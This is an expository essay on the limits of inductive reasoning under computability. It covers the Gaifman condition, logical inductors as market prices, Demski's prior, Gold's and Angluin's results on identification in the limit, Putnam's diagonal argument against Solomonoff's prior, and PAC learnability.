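The strong Cournot condition, which requires every consistent sentence to have positive probability, can be incompatible with the Gaifman condition. In a language whose only name is "Ann", the sentence "Ann is tall and someone is not tall" is consistent, because there may be a short person without a name. But the Gaifman condition sets the probability of an existence claim by trying out the available names, so the sentence must have the same probability as "Ann is tall and Ann is not tall", which is zero.

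Infinitely many spare names would solve this particular problem. Any sentence uses only finitely many names, and a consistent sentence has a model whose objects we can number, so there are enough spare names to name every object. Every consistent sentence then has a separating model, so the two Cournot conditions are equivalent.

But spare names are not always available. Suppose the only names in an endless row of dominoes are "the first domino", "the one after the first", "the one after that" and so on. First-order logic allows the sentence "the first domino falls, every domino that falls knocks over the next, and some domino does not fall", because a model can contain extra dominoes that we never reach by counting from the first. But the sentence implies that every named domino falls, so the Gaifman condition gives it probability zero.

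If we add a name for one of the extra dominoes, the sentence can have a positive probability. But then watching the first, second, third and all later dominoes fall in turn no longer guarantees that "all dominoes fall" will approach certainty, because that law also has instances that use the new names. Hutter and colleagues met the same problem with the description operator, a symbol meaning "the one object such that". They left it out of their logic because it can pick out objects that counting never reaches.

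### Is the condition a norm of rationality?

The reasoner who stalls at 0.6 is still coherent. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) describes coherence as the usual foundation for treating probabilities as rational degrees of belief. Coherence requires a reasoner's probabilities to respect logical consequence and to add up correctly over finitely many alternatives. The case for the Gaifman condition therefore has to rest on something other than coherence.

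Mercier and colleagues suggest three motivations for the Gaifman condition. An empiricist may hold that no uncertainty about a law should remain after an infinite sequence of observations is complete. Someone more practical may accept that there are objects outside the sequence but insist that inductive logic is meant to help us with the ones we will encounter. And statisticians already define the long-run properties of their methods in terms of infinite sequences of observations. The domino example provides another argument. If the row contains only dominoes that we can reach by counting, then anyone who accepts that the first falls and that each knocks over the next ought to be certain that they all fall. The Gaifman condition guarantees this certainty, which the axioms of probability alone do not.

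These arguments are persuasive when the objects form a list, but much weaker for domains such as the real numbers or the points of space. Suppose a language has names only for fractions. Every instance of the law "no number multiplied by itself gives 2" is then provable, so the first n instances together have probability 1 for every n, and the Gaifman condition requires the law to have probability 1 as well. But √2 is a counterexample among the real numbers, so a reasoner who satisfied the condition would be certain of a false law before making any observations.

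The Gaifman condition can fail even if every real number has a name. If a dart lands at a random point on a line, with no point favoured, then each point has probability zero of being hit, and so does any finite set of points. The condition would then give "the dart hits some point" probability zero, although it is certain. Statisticians use countably additive probability models like this one every day. Gaifman and Snir note that when the domain is uncountable, meaning too large to list, countable additivity no longer implies the condition. Calling everyone who uses such a model irrational would be odd, so the condition is better seen as an assumption about the domain and its names than as a requirement on all rational belief. It has a drawback even for whole numbers, because no algorithm can compute probabilities that satisfy it for all of arithmetic, as Mercier and colleagues show.

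One can often choose a domain that suits the condition. Hutter and colleagues sketch a learning agent that numbers its observations and considers the law "for every k, if observation k is a raven, then it is black". Every observation has a number, so any exception to the law has a name. This law is weaker than "all ravens are black" because an unobserved white raven does not contradict it. For software, numbering the cases need not weaken the claim, because each input to a program is a finite string of symbols and a single numbered list can include them all.

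## Can a computer hold well-behaved beliefs about every law of arithmetic?

The Gaifman condition makes a law's probability depend on the probabilities of its instances. This leaves room for doubt about ravens or coin tosses, because nobody knows the instances in advance. In arithmetic, calculation can settle each instance of a Π1 sentence, so the condition leaves no room for doubt about any law. No computer program can satisfy the condition, even one that runs forever and can revise its answers any number of times.

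### How the condition turns probability into truth

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It consists of basic rules for addition and multiplication, plus the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA can prove the result of any correct finite calculation. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if PA is consistent, there are sentences it neither proves nor refutes.

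Suppose a reasoner gives every theorem of PA probability 1, obeys the probability axioms and satisfies the Gaifman condition. Each instance of a true Π1 sentence is provable by calculation, so the first n instances together have probability 1 for every n, and the Gaifman condition then gives the sentence itself probability 1. If a Π1 sentence is false, PA proves that some particular number is a counterexample, so the sentence has probability 0. These conditions alone therefore make the reasoner certain and correct about Goldbach's conjecture, whether or not PA can prove it.

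The same step works for Π2 sentences. One instance of "there are infinitely many twin primes" is "there is a pair of twin primes above 1000". This is the negation of a Π1 sentence, so the reasoner already gives it probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The Π2 sentence therefore has probability 1 if all its instances are true and 0 if any is false. Repeating the step covers sentences with any number of alternating quantifiers. Mercier and colleagues use this argument to prove that the only assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic that satisfies the condition gives 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one.

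Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic can define truth in arithmetic. Logicians give each sentence a code number, so that formulas about numbers can describe sentences. Suppose a formula True(x) held for exactly the code numbers of true sentences. We could then use a technique of Gödel's to write a sentence L equivalent to "the code number of L does not satisfy True". L would be true if and only if it was not true, so no such formula exists.

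If a formula of arithmetic defined the reasoner's probabilities, then "x is the code number of a sentence with probability 1" would define truth, which contradicts Tarski's theorem. Arithmetic can define whatever a program computes, and also the limit of a program's successive outputs, so no program can compute the reasoner's probabilities or produce successive outputs that converge to them. Even a machine that could determine whether any given program eventually stops couldn't compute them, because arithmetic can define its outputs too.

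Gaifman and Snir knew of this problem. Their framework interprets every sentence in the ordinary whole numbers, so their axioms directly give each arithmetical truth probability 1. Some models of PA also contain extra "numbers" that counting from 0 never reaches, like the extra dominoes. Mercier and colleagues show that allowing these models does not avoid the problem as long as the Gaifman condition is still required.

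### Replacing truth with proof

Mercier and colleagues then drop the Gaifman condition and keep two weaker axioms: every theorem of PA has probability 1, and if PA proves that A and B cannot both be true, then P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B). Some probabilities that obey these axioms are limit-computable.

We can build well-behaved beliefs about arithmetic from a complete theory, which contains either A or not-A for every sentence A. To construct the theory, we start with the theorems of Peano arithmetic and go through a list of all the sentences of the language. We add each sentence unless its negation follows from what is already there, in which case we add the negation. Sentences in the resulting theory get probability 1 and all others get 0. A program can't do this directly, because it may never be able to rule out a proof of the negation. But it can add each sentence provisionally and reverse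 the decision if a proof appears. A reversal may change later decisions, but each decision changes only finitely many times.

Observation cannot change a prior that assigns every claim a probability of zero or one. Mercier and colleagues therefore build several complete theories from different starting claims, such as "raven 1 is black" and "raven 1 is not black", and take a weighted average. Observations then shift weight from some theories to others.

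They still find the result "wholly unsatisfying". If the program's current output for a sentence is 0.8, the limit might be 0.1 or 0.95, and nothing at that stage shows whether 0.8 is too high or too low. An algorithm that approached its limit from below would at least establish that the limit was at least 0.8. Statisticians also rely on limits, but their theory guarantees how quickly errors shrink as the sample grows, and this program has no such guarantee.

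A better algorithm cannot solve the problem either. If a program could compute these probabilities to any desired accuracy, we could use it to go through the list of sentences and choose each sentence or its negation, taking whichever the program first found to have a positive probability together with the earlier choices. This would generate a complete and consistent theory that includes PA, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. No program can approach every probability from below, either. Since P(A) = 1 − P(¬A), a lower bound on the probability of ¬A gives an upper bound on that of A, so such a program could compute every probability to any desired accuracy.

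### Demski's prior and the doubt that checking cannot remove

Abram Demski proposed a more natural limit-computable prior in 2012. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes a variant that generates programs by coin tosses, so that shorter programs are more likely. It treats each program's output as a list of claims and adds them to a theory if they are consistent with PA and everything accepted so far. Otherwise it discards the program and draws another. If this process continues forever, it produces a complete theory with probability 1. A sentence's prior probability is the chance that it ends up in the theory.

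Every sentence consistent with PA has a positive prior. For example, if a 100-bit program prints only such a sentence, the sentence's prior is at least 2^−100, because that program might be drawn first.

This also means that some doubts are permanent. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but PA cannot prove it. Then its negation, "some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes", is consistent with PA, and a short program prints it, so it has positive probability. Checking more even numbers can't reduce that probability, because all the true instances of the conjecture are theorems and had probability 1 from the start. This probability belongs to models of PA in which the exception is one of the extra numbers. The conjecture's probability therefore stays below 1, just as the probability of the law about ravens stalled at 0.6.

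The order in which a reasoner learns proofs can also distort its beliefs. Learning that A implies B tends to lower belief in A and raise belief in B. For example, people may trust the axiom of choice less once they learn it implies that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). *All Mathematicians are Trollable* argues that someone who chooses which valid proofs to show a computable Bayesian reasoner can use this effect to push its belief in an undecided sentence up or down almost without limit. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior that avoids the problem by drawing sentences at random and rejecting any that contradict earlier ones under propositional logic alone. An undecided sentence's probability never falls below the chance that it will be drawn next, so no sequence of proofs can push that probability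 arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

### Certainty about Π1 sentences alone

Perhaps the Gaifman condition is too strong only because it covers every level of quantifiers. One could keep it for Π1 sentences, the laws that a single counterexample refutes, and drop it for the rest. This requirement alone is easy to meet. A program can give each Π1 sentence probability 1, search for a counterexample, and switch to 0 if it finds one. Its outputs converge to the truth for every Π1 sentence, but it would have little practical use. It would still give the disproved Mertens conjecture probability 1, because nobody has computed a counterexample.

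The difficulty comes from combining these beliefs with beliefs about other sentences. Will Sawin and Demski proved a theorem about this in July 2013 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* states that converging to probability 1 on true Π1 sentences, together with some plausible coherence properties, forces "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" on some short true Π2 sentences. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe the result as an incompatibility between four requirements:

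- A computable process approximates the beliefs.
- The beliefs are non-dogmatic, so only a proof or a refutation can justify a limit of 1 or 0.
- Belief in a true Π1 sentence approaches 1 as the examples seen come to include every case.
- The beliefs are coherent in a very weak sense.

A sentence about the process itself shows why they conflict. Suppose that the estimates for every sentence converge, that every true Π1 sentence has limit 1, and that the limits of two sentences add up to at most 1 if PA proves they cannot both be true. Gödel's technique gives us a sentence D equivalent to

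"for every k ≥ 1, some estimate for D after stage k is below 1/k".

D is a Π2 sentence, because a computation can check each estimate. If D were false, then for some k every estimate after stage k would be at least 1/k. That statement, call it C, would be a true Π1 sentence and have limit 1. But C contradicts D, so D would have limit 0, which is impossible if its estimates stay at or above 1/k. D is therefore true, which means that for every k, some estimate after stage k is below 1/k. Since the estimates converge, their limit must be 0, so the process becomes certain in the limit that a true sentence is false.

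The program that searches for counterexamples meets these assumptions if it assigns probability 0 to every sentence without the Π1 form, but it is then wrong about every true Π2 sentence. Requiring more coherence makes the problem worse. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable process can satisfy the requirement on Π1 sentences and also have limits that obey all the probability axioms.

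### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give up certainty about true Π1 sentences and ask what a program can achieve without it. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.75 is a price of 75 cents. The computation runs in steps called "days", each with more resources than the last. Each day, a slow process adds theorems to a list and the reasoner sets new prices.

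A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at these prices. It is efficient if its computing time on day n is at most polynomial in n. The theorems so far rule out some assignments of true and false to sentences, and we value a trader's holdings under every assignment that remains. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

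Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day earns 50 cents on each once the proof is on the list, and its profits grow without limit. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining assignment. An unexploitable market cannot offer such opportunities indefinitely.

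A sentence about its own price could make it impossible to set that price. For example, "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" is true if the price is below 50 cents, so a trader should buy it, but at any higher price, or at exactly 50 cents, it is false and the trader should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders' orders to vary continuously with prices, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single large trader and each day finds prices at which that trader cannot profit.

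Prices converge because, if they kept swinging, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limits obey the probability axioms for a similar reason. Garrabrant and colleagues collected from earlier work 17 requirements for reasoning about unproved mathematics. They designed the algorithm to meet only two of these: it must be computable, and no practical betting scheme can exploit it. They showed that ten others follow.

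| Requirement | Meaning | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Computable approximability | A program assigns and refines the probabilities | Yes |
| Coherence in the limit | The limits obey the probability axioms | Yes |
| Approximate coherence | Probabilities respect logical relations before proofs arrive | Yes |
| Statistical patterns | Without better information, a claim gets the frequency with which similar claims are true | Yes |
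| Calibration | About 30% of claims given probability 0.3 are true | Yes |
| Non-dogmatism | Only proof or refutation justifies lasting certainty | Yes |
| Uniform non-dogmatism | Every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list keeps a positive probability | Yes |
| Universal inductivity | With enough time, sequence prediction is about as good as with an ideal universal predictor | Yes |
| Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities roughly follow Bayes' rule | Yes |
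| Introspection | Beliefs about one's own beliefs are accurate | Yes |
| Self-trust | The reasoner expects its later beliefs to be more accurate | Yes |
| Approximate inexploitability | No practical betting scheme earns unlimited profits | Yes |
| Gaifman inductivity | Belief in a true Π1 sentence approaches 1 as the examples accumulate | No |
| Efficiency | The algorithm is fast enough to use | No |
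| Decision rationality | Computing effort goes to the questions that matter for a decision | No |
| Counterpossible questions | "What if this theorem were false?" gets a sensible answer | Unclear |
| Old evidence | A new theory gains support from known facts that it explains | Unclear |

The approximation to Demski's prior in *Inductive Coherence* is not guaranteed to meet the statistical requirement. A logical inductor, by contrast, learns to give "the nth digit of π is a 7" a probability of about 10% for large n, if no efficient method can predict digits that far out.

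### What a logical inductor would conclude about Goldbach's conjecture

A logical inductor can be confident in an instance of a law long before that instance is proved. For example, the sentence "10^(10^n) is the sum of two primes" takes only a few symbols to write for each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but by n = 100 a direct search is hopeless. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, all these sentences are theorems, because a finite calculation could prove each one. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any efficiently generated list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying the underpriced shares and waiting for the proofs.

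The price of the conjecture itself tends to 1 if PA proves it, and to 0 if it is false, because a calculation then refutes it. If the conjecture is true but PA cannot prove it, the price tends to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

A trader that bets on an exception shows why the price cannot tend to 1 without a proof. It spends 50 cents on a share of "there is an exception" when the share's price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. If that price tended to 0, the trader would collect ever more shares, and since PA never rules out an exception, its possible winnings would grow without limit.

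An actual bookmaker would never have to pay this trader, because in this case there is no exception. The trader wins only in truth assignments that PA cannot rule out. No program can exclude those assignments, because it would have to decide which Π1 sentences are true. This is a reply to the reasonable objection that a bet which never pays is no reason to keep doubting the conjecture.

Nobody knows whether PA can prove Goldbach's conjecture, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives a definite example of a law that PA cannot prove. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove the true Π1 sentence "No proof in PA ends in a contradiction." A logical inductor based on PA learns to expect no contradiction among proofs of up to n symbols, for ever larger n, but the probability it assigns to the whole law stays below 1. Staying below 1 on some true Π1 sentences is also how it avoids Sawin and Demski's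 problem. For a logical inductor, D is false and the probability of the true Π1 sentence C has a limit below 1, so D can keep a positive probability.

### Which requirement to give up

One response is to keep the Gaifman condition and accept that no program can meet it. The prior of Hutter and colleagues does this, and it has some appeal as a definition of perfect generalisation. An ideal is most useful when we can measure progress towards it, but Garrabrant and colleagues note that this prior has no computable approximation, so even a program with unlimited time would not converge to it.

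Another option is to restrict the language. Haldane's rule satisfies the condition and can be computed on a pocket calculator, because it uses numbers only as labels for cases. Gaifman and Snir similarly proposed calling a prior definable if arithmetic can define its values for simple empirical sentences, such as "toss 7 lands heads and toss 8 does not". These values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of including arithmetic, since the definition no longer covers the more complex hypotheses that scientists need it to express. One could also allow arithmetical sentences up to a fixed level of quantifiers, but Mercier and colleagues point out that the probabilities are computable only if every quantifier has a bound, as in "every even number up to 10^100". This restriction, which they call "draconian", removes the infinite laws that made induction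 a problem.

For a reasoner that must handle arithmetic, dropping the condition seems the best choice. This does less harm than it appears to, at least in the limit. If a true law has a limiting probability of 0.9, every finite set of its instances still has probability 1, so the remaining 0.1 covers only exceptions that counting never reaches. A programmer who wants to know whether a program will ever overwrite a protected file does not care about those. But on any given day, a probability of 0.9 may also reflect a real chance of a very large finite exception, like those to the Mertens conjecture, and the probability alone does not distinguish the two.

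Mercier and colleagues' complaint about limit-computable probabilities also applies to logical inductors. A logical inductor's guarantees about timing hold only in the limit, and they don't specify the day by which its prices become reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor would still meet the definition if every price on day 23 were set to 0, since prices on any finite set of days don't affect whether it qualifies. They describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

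Mercier and colleagues suggest weakening coherence so that a reasoner need not know every theorem but can conclude B once it has learned A and "A implies B". Logical inductors already relax coherence on any particular day, though they become coherent in the limit. Stronger axioms can also resolve some of the remaining doubts. An inductor based on the usual axioms of set theory would become certain that PA is consistent, because set theory proves it, but would never become certain that set theory itself is consistent.

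## What can a learning procedure be guaranteed to find?

A logical inductor gives each law a probability. Many learning programs instead output a single hypothesis, such as a grammar or a classifier, and revise it as examples arrive. Such a program can settle on the right hypothesis without anyone being able to tell, just as a search for counterexamples to a true law never shows that there are none.

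### Learning from positive examples

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proposed a model of how a machine could learn to speak a language. A language in this model is any set of strings. Since we can number the strings, we can also use sets of whole numbers as examples of languages. A teacher picks a target set from a family that the learner knows and presents its members one at a time. The teacher may present them in any order and repeat them, but must eventually present every member. After each example the learner names a set. It identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, it always names the target. A family is identifiable if a single learner succeeds on every set in it, whatever the order of presentation.

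The lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) give a sample game in which a learner guesses a set of numbers from examples of its members. After the example 6, the learner guesses {6}. After 18, it guesses the multiples of 6, and it keeps this guess when 60 arrives. The next example, 14, is not a multiple of 6, so the learner changes its guess to the even numbers. Nobody tells the learner whether a guess is right, and an odd number may still come and rule out the even numbers.

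Some infinite families of sets are easy to identify. For the family of all finite sets, the learner can name the set of examples seen so far, which stops growing once every member has appeared. But Gold proved that no learner can identify a family that contains all the finite sets and at least one infinite set.

If the members of the infinite set are s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the teacher first repeats s₁ until the learner names {s₁}. The learner must eventually do so, or it would fail when {s₁} is the target. The teacher then repeats s₂ until the learner names {s₁, s₂}, then s₃ until it names {s₁, s₂, s₃}, and continues in this way. Every member of the infinite set eventually appears, so this is a permitted presentation of that set. But the learner names a finite set infinitely often, so it never settles on the infinite one.

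Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, corrects two common misreadings of the theorem. The first correction is that the difficulty comes from how the languages in a family nest inside one another, not from the complexity of any one language. Any single language can be learned by a learner that always names it, and even an infinite family can be learned if no two of its languages share a sentence. The second is that the theorem applies even to learners with biases, because the proof covers every function from examples to guesses, including one that prefers simple hypotheses or has a limited memory.

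The theorem depends on the lack of negative examples, because positive examples can never rule out a set that contains the whole target. Suppose instead that the teacher labels every number as inside or outside the target, and the learner has a list of the family and a program that decides membership in each set. The learner can then name the first set on the list that fits all the labels so far. Every wrong set ahead of the target disagrees with it about some number, and the label of that number eventually rules the set out.

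### Angluin's condition

Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which families are identifiable from positive examples. Her condition uses telltales. A telltale for a set L is a finite part T of L such that no other set in the family both contains T and lies inside L. Once all of T has appeared, the learner can safely guess L. If the target is another set, it contains T and so must have a member outside L, which will eventually appear and show that the guess is wrong.

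Angluin proved that a family of sets is identifiable exactly when every set in it has a telltale and a program can generate the telltales' members. A set's telltale is a finite subset of it that is not contained in any of the set's proper subsets in the family. The learner goes through a list of the family's sets and chooses the first one that contains all the examples so far and whose telltale members generated so far are all among those examples. A finite set is its own telltale. The infinite set in Gold's family has no telltale, because each of its finite subsets is also in the family.

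A second family is closer to the problem of universal laws. It contains the set of all positive whole numbers and, for each number k, the set of all of them except k. If the full set is left out, the family is identifiable, because the learner can always guess that the missing number is the smallest one not yet seen. No learner can identify every set in the family once the full set is included, because any finite collection of numbers also fits a set that omits only a number not yet seen. A learner that sees only cases in which a law holds, in arbitrary order, therefore cannot reliably determine, even in the limit, whether the law has one exception or none.

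A learner can try to avoid overgeneralising by naming the smallest set that fits the examples and changing its guess only when a new example contradicts it. If such a learner succeeds, it never guesses too large a set, because positive examples could not correct that mistake. However, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes an identifiable family that no such learner can identify. Whether the family contains certain smaller sets depends on whether certain programs stop, and a cautious learner would have to work this out before guessing a larger set. A successful learner for this family must sometimes guess too large a set and withdraw the guess without having seen a counterexample.

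Recent work makes the task easier by allowing the learner several guesses or giving it richer data. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) extends Angluin's condition to learners that output several guesses and succeed if the target is among them. For example, two guesses are enough when the target is a set of numbers that leaves out at most one number. The learner guesses "all numbers" and "all numbers except the smallest not yet seen". *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) reports that Peng and colleagues made much larger families identifiable by also showing the learner the computation steps of a machine that accepts the strings.

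### Putnam's construction

A predictor outputs a probability for the next item in a sequence, as Laplace's rule does. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that Carnap's inductive logic should provide a predictor that a computer can run and that eventually detects any pattern a computer can generate. He then showed that no such predictor exists.

Take any program that reads a finite string of 0s and 1s and outputs the probability that the next digit is 1. We can build a sequence that defeats it:

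1. Run the program on the digits so far.
2. If it gives 1 a probability of 1/2 or less, write 1. Otherwise write 0.
3. Go back to step 1.

The program never assigns a probability above 1/2 to the digit that comes next, so it does no better than a coin toss. Yet the sequence is computable, because the three steps form a program that generates it. A predictor built around that program would predict every digit correctly with certainty.

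Against Laplace's rule, the construction produces a very simple sequence. The rule gives 1 the successive probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, so the digits are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Laplace's rule cannot detect this obvious alternation because it only counts how often each digit has occurred. If we added a check for alternating digits, the same three steps would produce a different sequence that defeats the improved program.

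### Solomonoff's prior

One way to try to beat Putnam's construction is to combine all the computable predictors into one. The combined predictor takes a weighted average of their predictions and uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards those that have done well. A predictor's loss on each digit is −log₂ of the probability it gave that digit, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit. If a predictor starts with weight w, the combined predictor gives any string at least w times the probability that predictor gives it. The combined predictor's total loss therefore exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long the sequence. For a weight of 2^−100, the excess is at most 100 bits.

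The combined predictor cannot be computable, by Putnam's argument. Computing it would require listing its members, which no program can do. A program can list all programs, but it can't pick out those that always produce an answer, because some run forever.

Ray Solomonoff's approach, which he published in 1964 and Leonid Levin later made rigorous, keeps the faulty programs in. Imagine a universal machine, one that can run any program, and feed it random coin tosses as its program. The Solomonoff prior of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

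M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p).

The sum M(x) includes every program p that makes the machine print x, unless a shorter beginning of p already does so. If a 100-bit program prints 1s forever, it contributes at least 2^−100 to every string of 1s, so the law "every digit is 1" has a positive prior. Laws with shorter programs tend to get higher priors, much as Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed. Some programs print a few digits and then stop printing, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x).

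The prior M appears to avoid Putnam's argument. We can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. A program can list all the priors that can be approximated this way, and M is one of them. For each other prior on the list, M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other prior gives it. M is therefore as good as any other prior in this class, up to a constant, whereas the class of computable predictors has no such member.

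The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg concluded in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018) that a diagonal argument still defeats the escape. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof. The probability that the next digit after a sequence x is 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). Lower bounds on the numerator and denominator give no lower bound on the ratio, so even though we can approximate M from below, we may not be able to approximate its predictions from below.

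Suppose we could compute the predictions of Solomonoff's predictor to any desired accuracy. We could then build a sequence by writing 1s until the approximation shows that the predicted probability of another 1 is above 1/2, writing a 0, and repeating. Each run of 1s must end, because an endless run would be computable and Solomonoff's predictor converges on every computable sequence. The whole sequence is therefore computable, but before each 0 the predictor gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, so it never converges on this sequence. This contradicts the convergence result, so the assumption is false.

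Solomonoff's predictions are limit-computable, but nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. Anyone who uses them has to stop the computation and predict. If a program determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. Widening the class of permitted predictors to all limit-computable ones doesn't help either because, as Sterkenburg points out, the diagonal argument also works at that level.

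Defenders of the prior treat it as a gold standard that practical methods approximate. The bound on total loss makes this attractive, because a predictor that loses only 100 bits more than the best explanation, over any length of time, would be excellent. Sterkenburg objects that any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limits on computation. The choice of machine also affects which hypotheses are simple, which brings back Goodman's problem. A machine with a built-in command for "grue" could make "all emeralds are grue" a shorter law than "all emeralds are green". Two universal machines can simulate each other, so the lengths of their shortest programs for a string differ by at most a constant, but for any particular string that constant can outweigh everything else. Sterkenburg advises examining which inductive bias a learner has and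 which data suit that bias, and this seems right for programs that people can run.

### Probably approximately correct learning

Gold's standard doesn't limit how many examples a learner may need. The probably approximately correct (PAC) model, which goes back to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984, gives a sample size in advance but doesn't require the hypothesis to be exactly right. It assumes that all cases, during training and afterwards, are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new case. For any ε and δ above zero, there must be a sample size at which a PAC learner's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution.

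Suppose a finite hypothesis space H contains the correct rule, and the learner outputs any hypothesis that fits all m labelled examples. A hypothesis with error above ε fits all of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. The chance that at least one such hypothesis fits is at most the sum of these probabilities, so it is below |H|(1 − ε)^m, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Since 1 − ε is less than e^−ε, the chance is below δ whenever

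m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 2^20 hypotheses (slightly more than a million) and ε and δ both at 0.01, ln |H| is about 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.61, so m is (13.86 + 4.61)/0.01, or about 1,850 examples. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only about 70 examples. If the space may not contain the correct rule, the learner can aim only for an error rate within one percentage point of the best available hypothesis's, and a standard bound then gives about 383,000 examples.

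The guarantee covers nearly all cases under one distribution, but the exceptions may be concentrated in one kind of input. Suppose one message in 200 is in Welsh. A spam filter could mislabel every Welsh message and still have an error of only 0.5%. If a company that receives half its messages in Welsh installs the filter, the error rises to 50%. Training on 1,850 examples would not rule this out, because the company's messages come from a different distribution. In the extreme case of inputs longer than any the training distribution can produce, the bound doesn't limit errors at all. More examples reduce ε but never bring it to zero, and guaranteeing an error of at most one in a million takes about 18.5 million examples.

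The bound also requires a restricted hypothesis space. Suppose 2m objects are equally likely to come up, and every way of labelling them "yes" or "no" is equally likely to be correct. After m examples, at least half of the objects remain unseen. For each unseen object, half of the labellings that fit the examples label it "yes" and half label it "no", so any learner mislabels half of the unseen objects on average. Its expected error is therefore at least 1/4, however large m is. Such theorems are called no-free-lunch results. Sterkenburg notes that their exact content depends on the learning problem and the definition of success, and that some weak definitions allow a learner that succeeds everywhere.

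An infinite hypothesis space can be restricted enough to be PAC learnable. The VC dimension of a hypothesis space, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of objects that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. For intervals of whole numbers it is 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three numbers and leaves out the middle one. In 1989 Blumer and colleagues proved that a hypothesis space is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

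A family can be learnable by Gold's standard but not by the PAC standard, or the reverse. The family of all finite sets is identifiable in the limit, but its VC dimension is infinite, so no sample size is large enough for every target. The family of sets that omit at most one number cannot be identified in the limit from positive examples alone, but it is PAC learnable because its VC dimension is 1. A PAC learner, which also sees negative examples, can guess the set of all numbers until the omitted number appears. If that number accounts for more than 1% of draws, the chance of missing it in 460 draws is less than 1%. If it is rarer, the learner may have the wrong law and still meet the PAC standard, because its guess is wrong on less than 1% of draws.

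### When the learner must be a program

The basic PAC definition allows any function from samples to hypotheses, whether or not a program can compute it. Agarwal and colleagues added a computability requirement in 2020. *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) presents one of their examples. For each i, hypothesis hᵢ labels the number 2i "yes". It also labels 2i + 1 "yes" if program i eventually stops on input i, and labels everything else "no". Each hypothesis labels at most two numbers "yes", so the VC dimension is finite and the class is PAC learnable.

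However, no program can learn it. If every example in the sample is "2i: yes", only hᵢ fits, so the learner must output a program for hᵢ. Running that program on 2i + 1 would reveal whether program i stops, and Alan Turing proved that no program can determine this for every i.

The learner can avoid the problem if it is allowed to output hypotheses from outside the class, because it can then use all sets of at most two numbers. But Sterkenburg proved that there is a PAC-learnable class that no computable learner can learn even with outside hypotheses, even though a program can recognise the class's members. He also showed that a computable learner can stay inside the class, with a sample size that a program can calculate, only if the class has finite VC dimension and a program can find a hypothesis in it with the fewest errors on any given sample.

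### Producing new members without naming the rule

A learner can sometimes produce new members of a set without being able to identify it, just as a fluent speaker may be unable to state a language's grammar. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a task of this kind, motivated by large language models. The teacher presents a target set as in Gold's model, but after each example the learner outputs a new number instead of naming a set. The learner generates in the limit if, from some point on, every output is a member of the target that the teacher has not yet presented. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm can do this for every family of infinite sets that we can arrange in a list, including families that no learner can identify.

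Arithmetic progressions show why the task is easier. Suppose the target is an evenly spaced sequence of integers that continues upwards forever and may also continue downwards forever. No learner can always identify it from positive examples, because finitely many examples can't show whether the sequence stops somewhere below the lowest number seen. But once 5 and 8 have appeared, the target must also contain 11, 14, 17 and so on in steps of 3.

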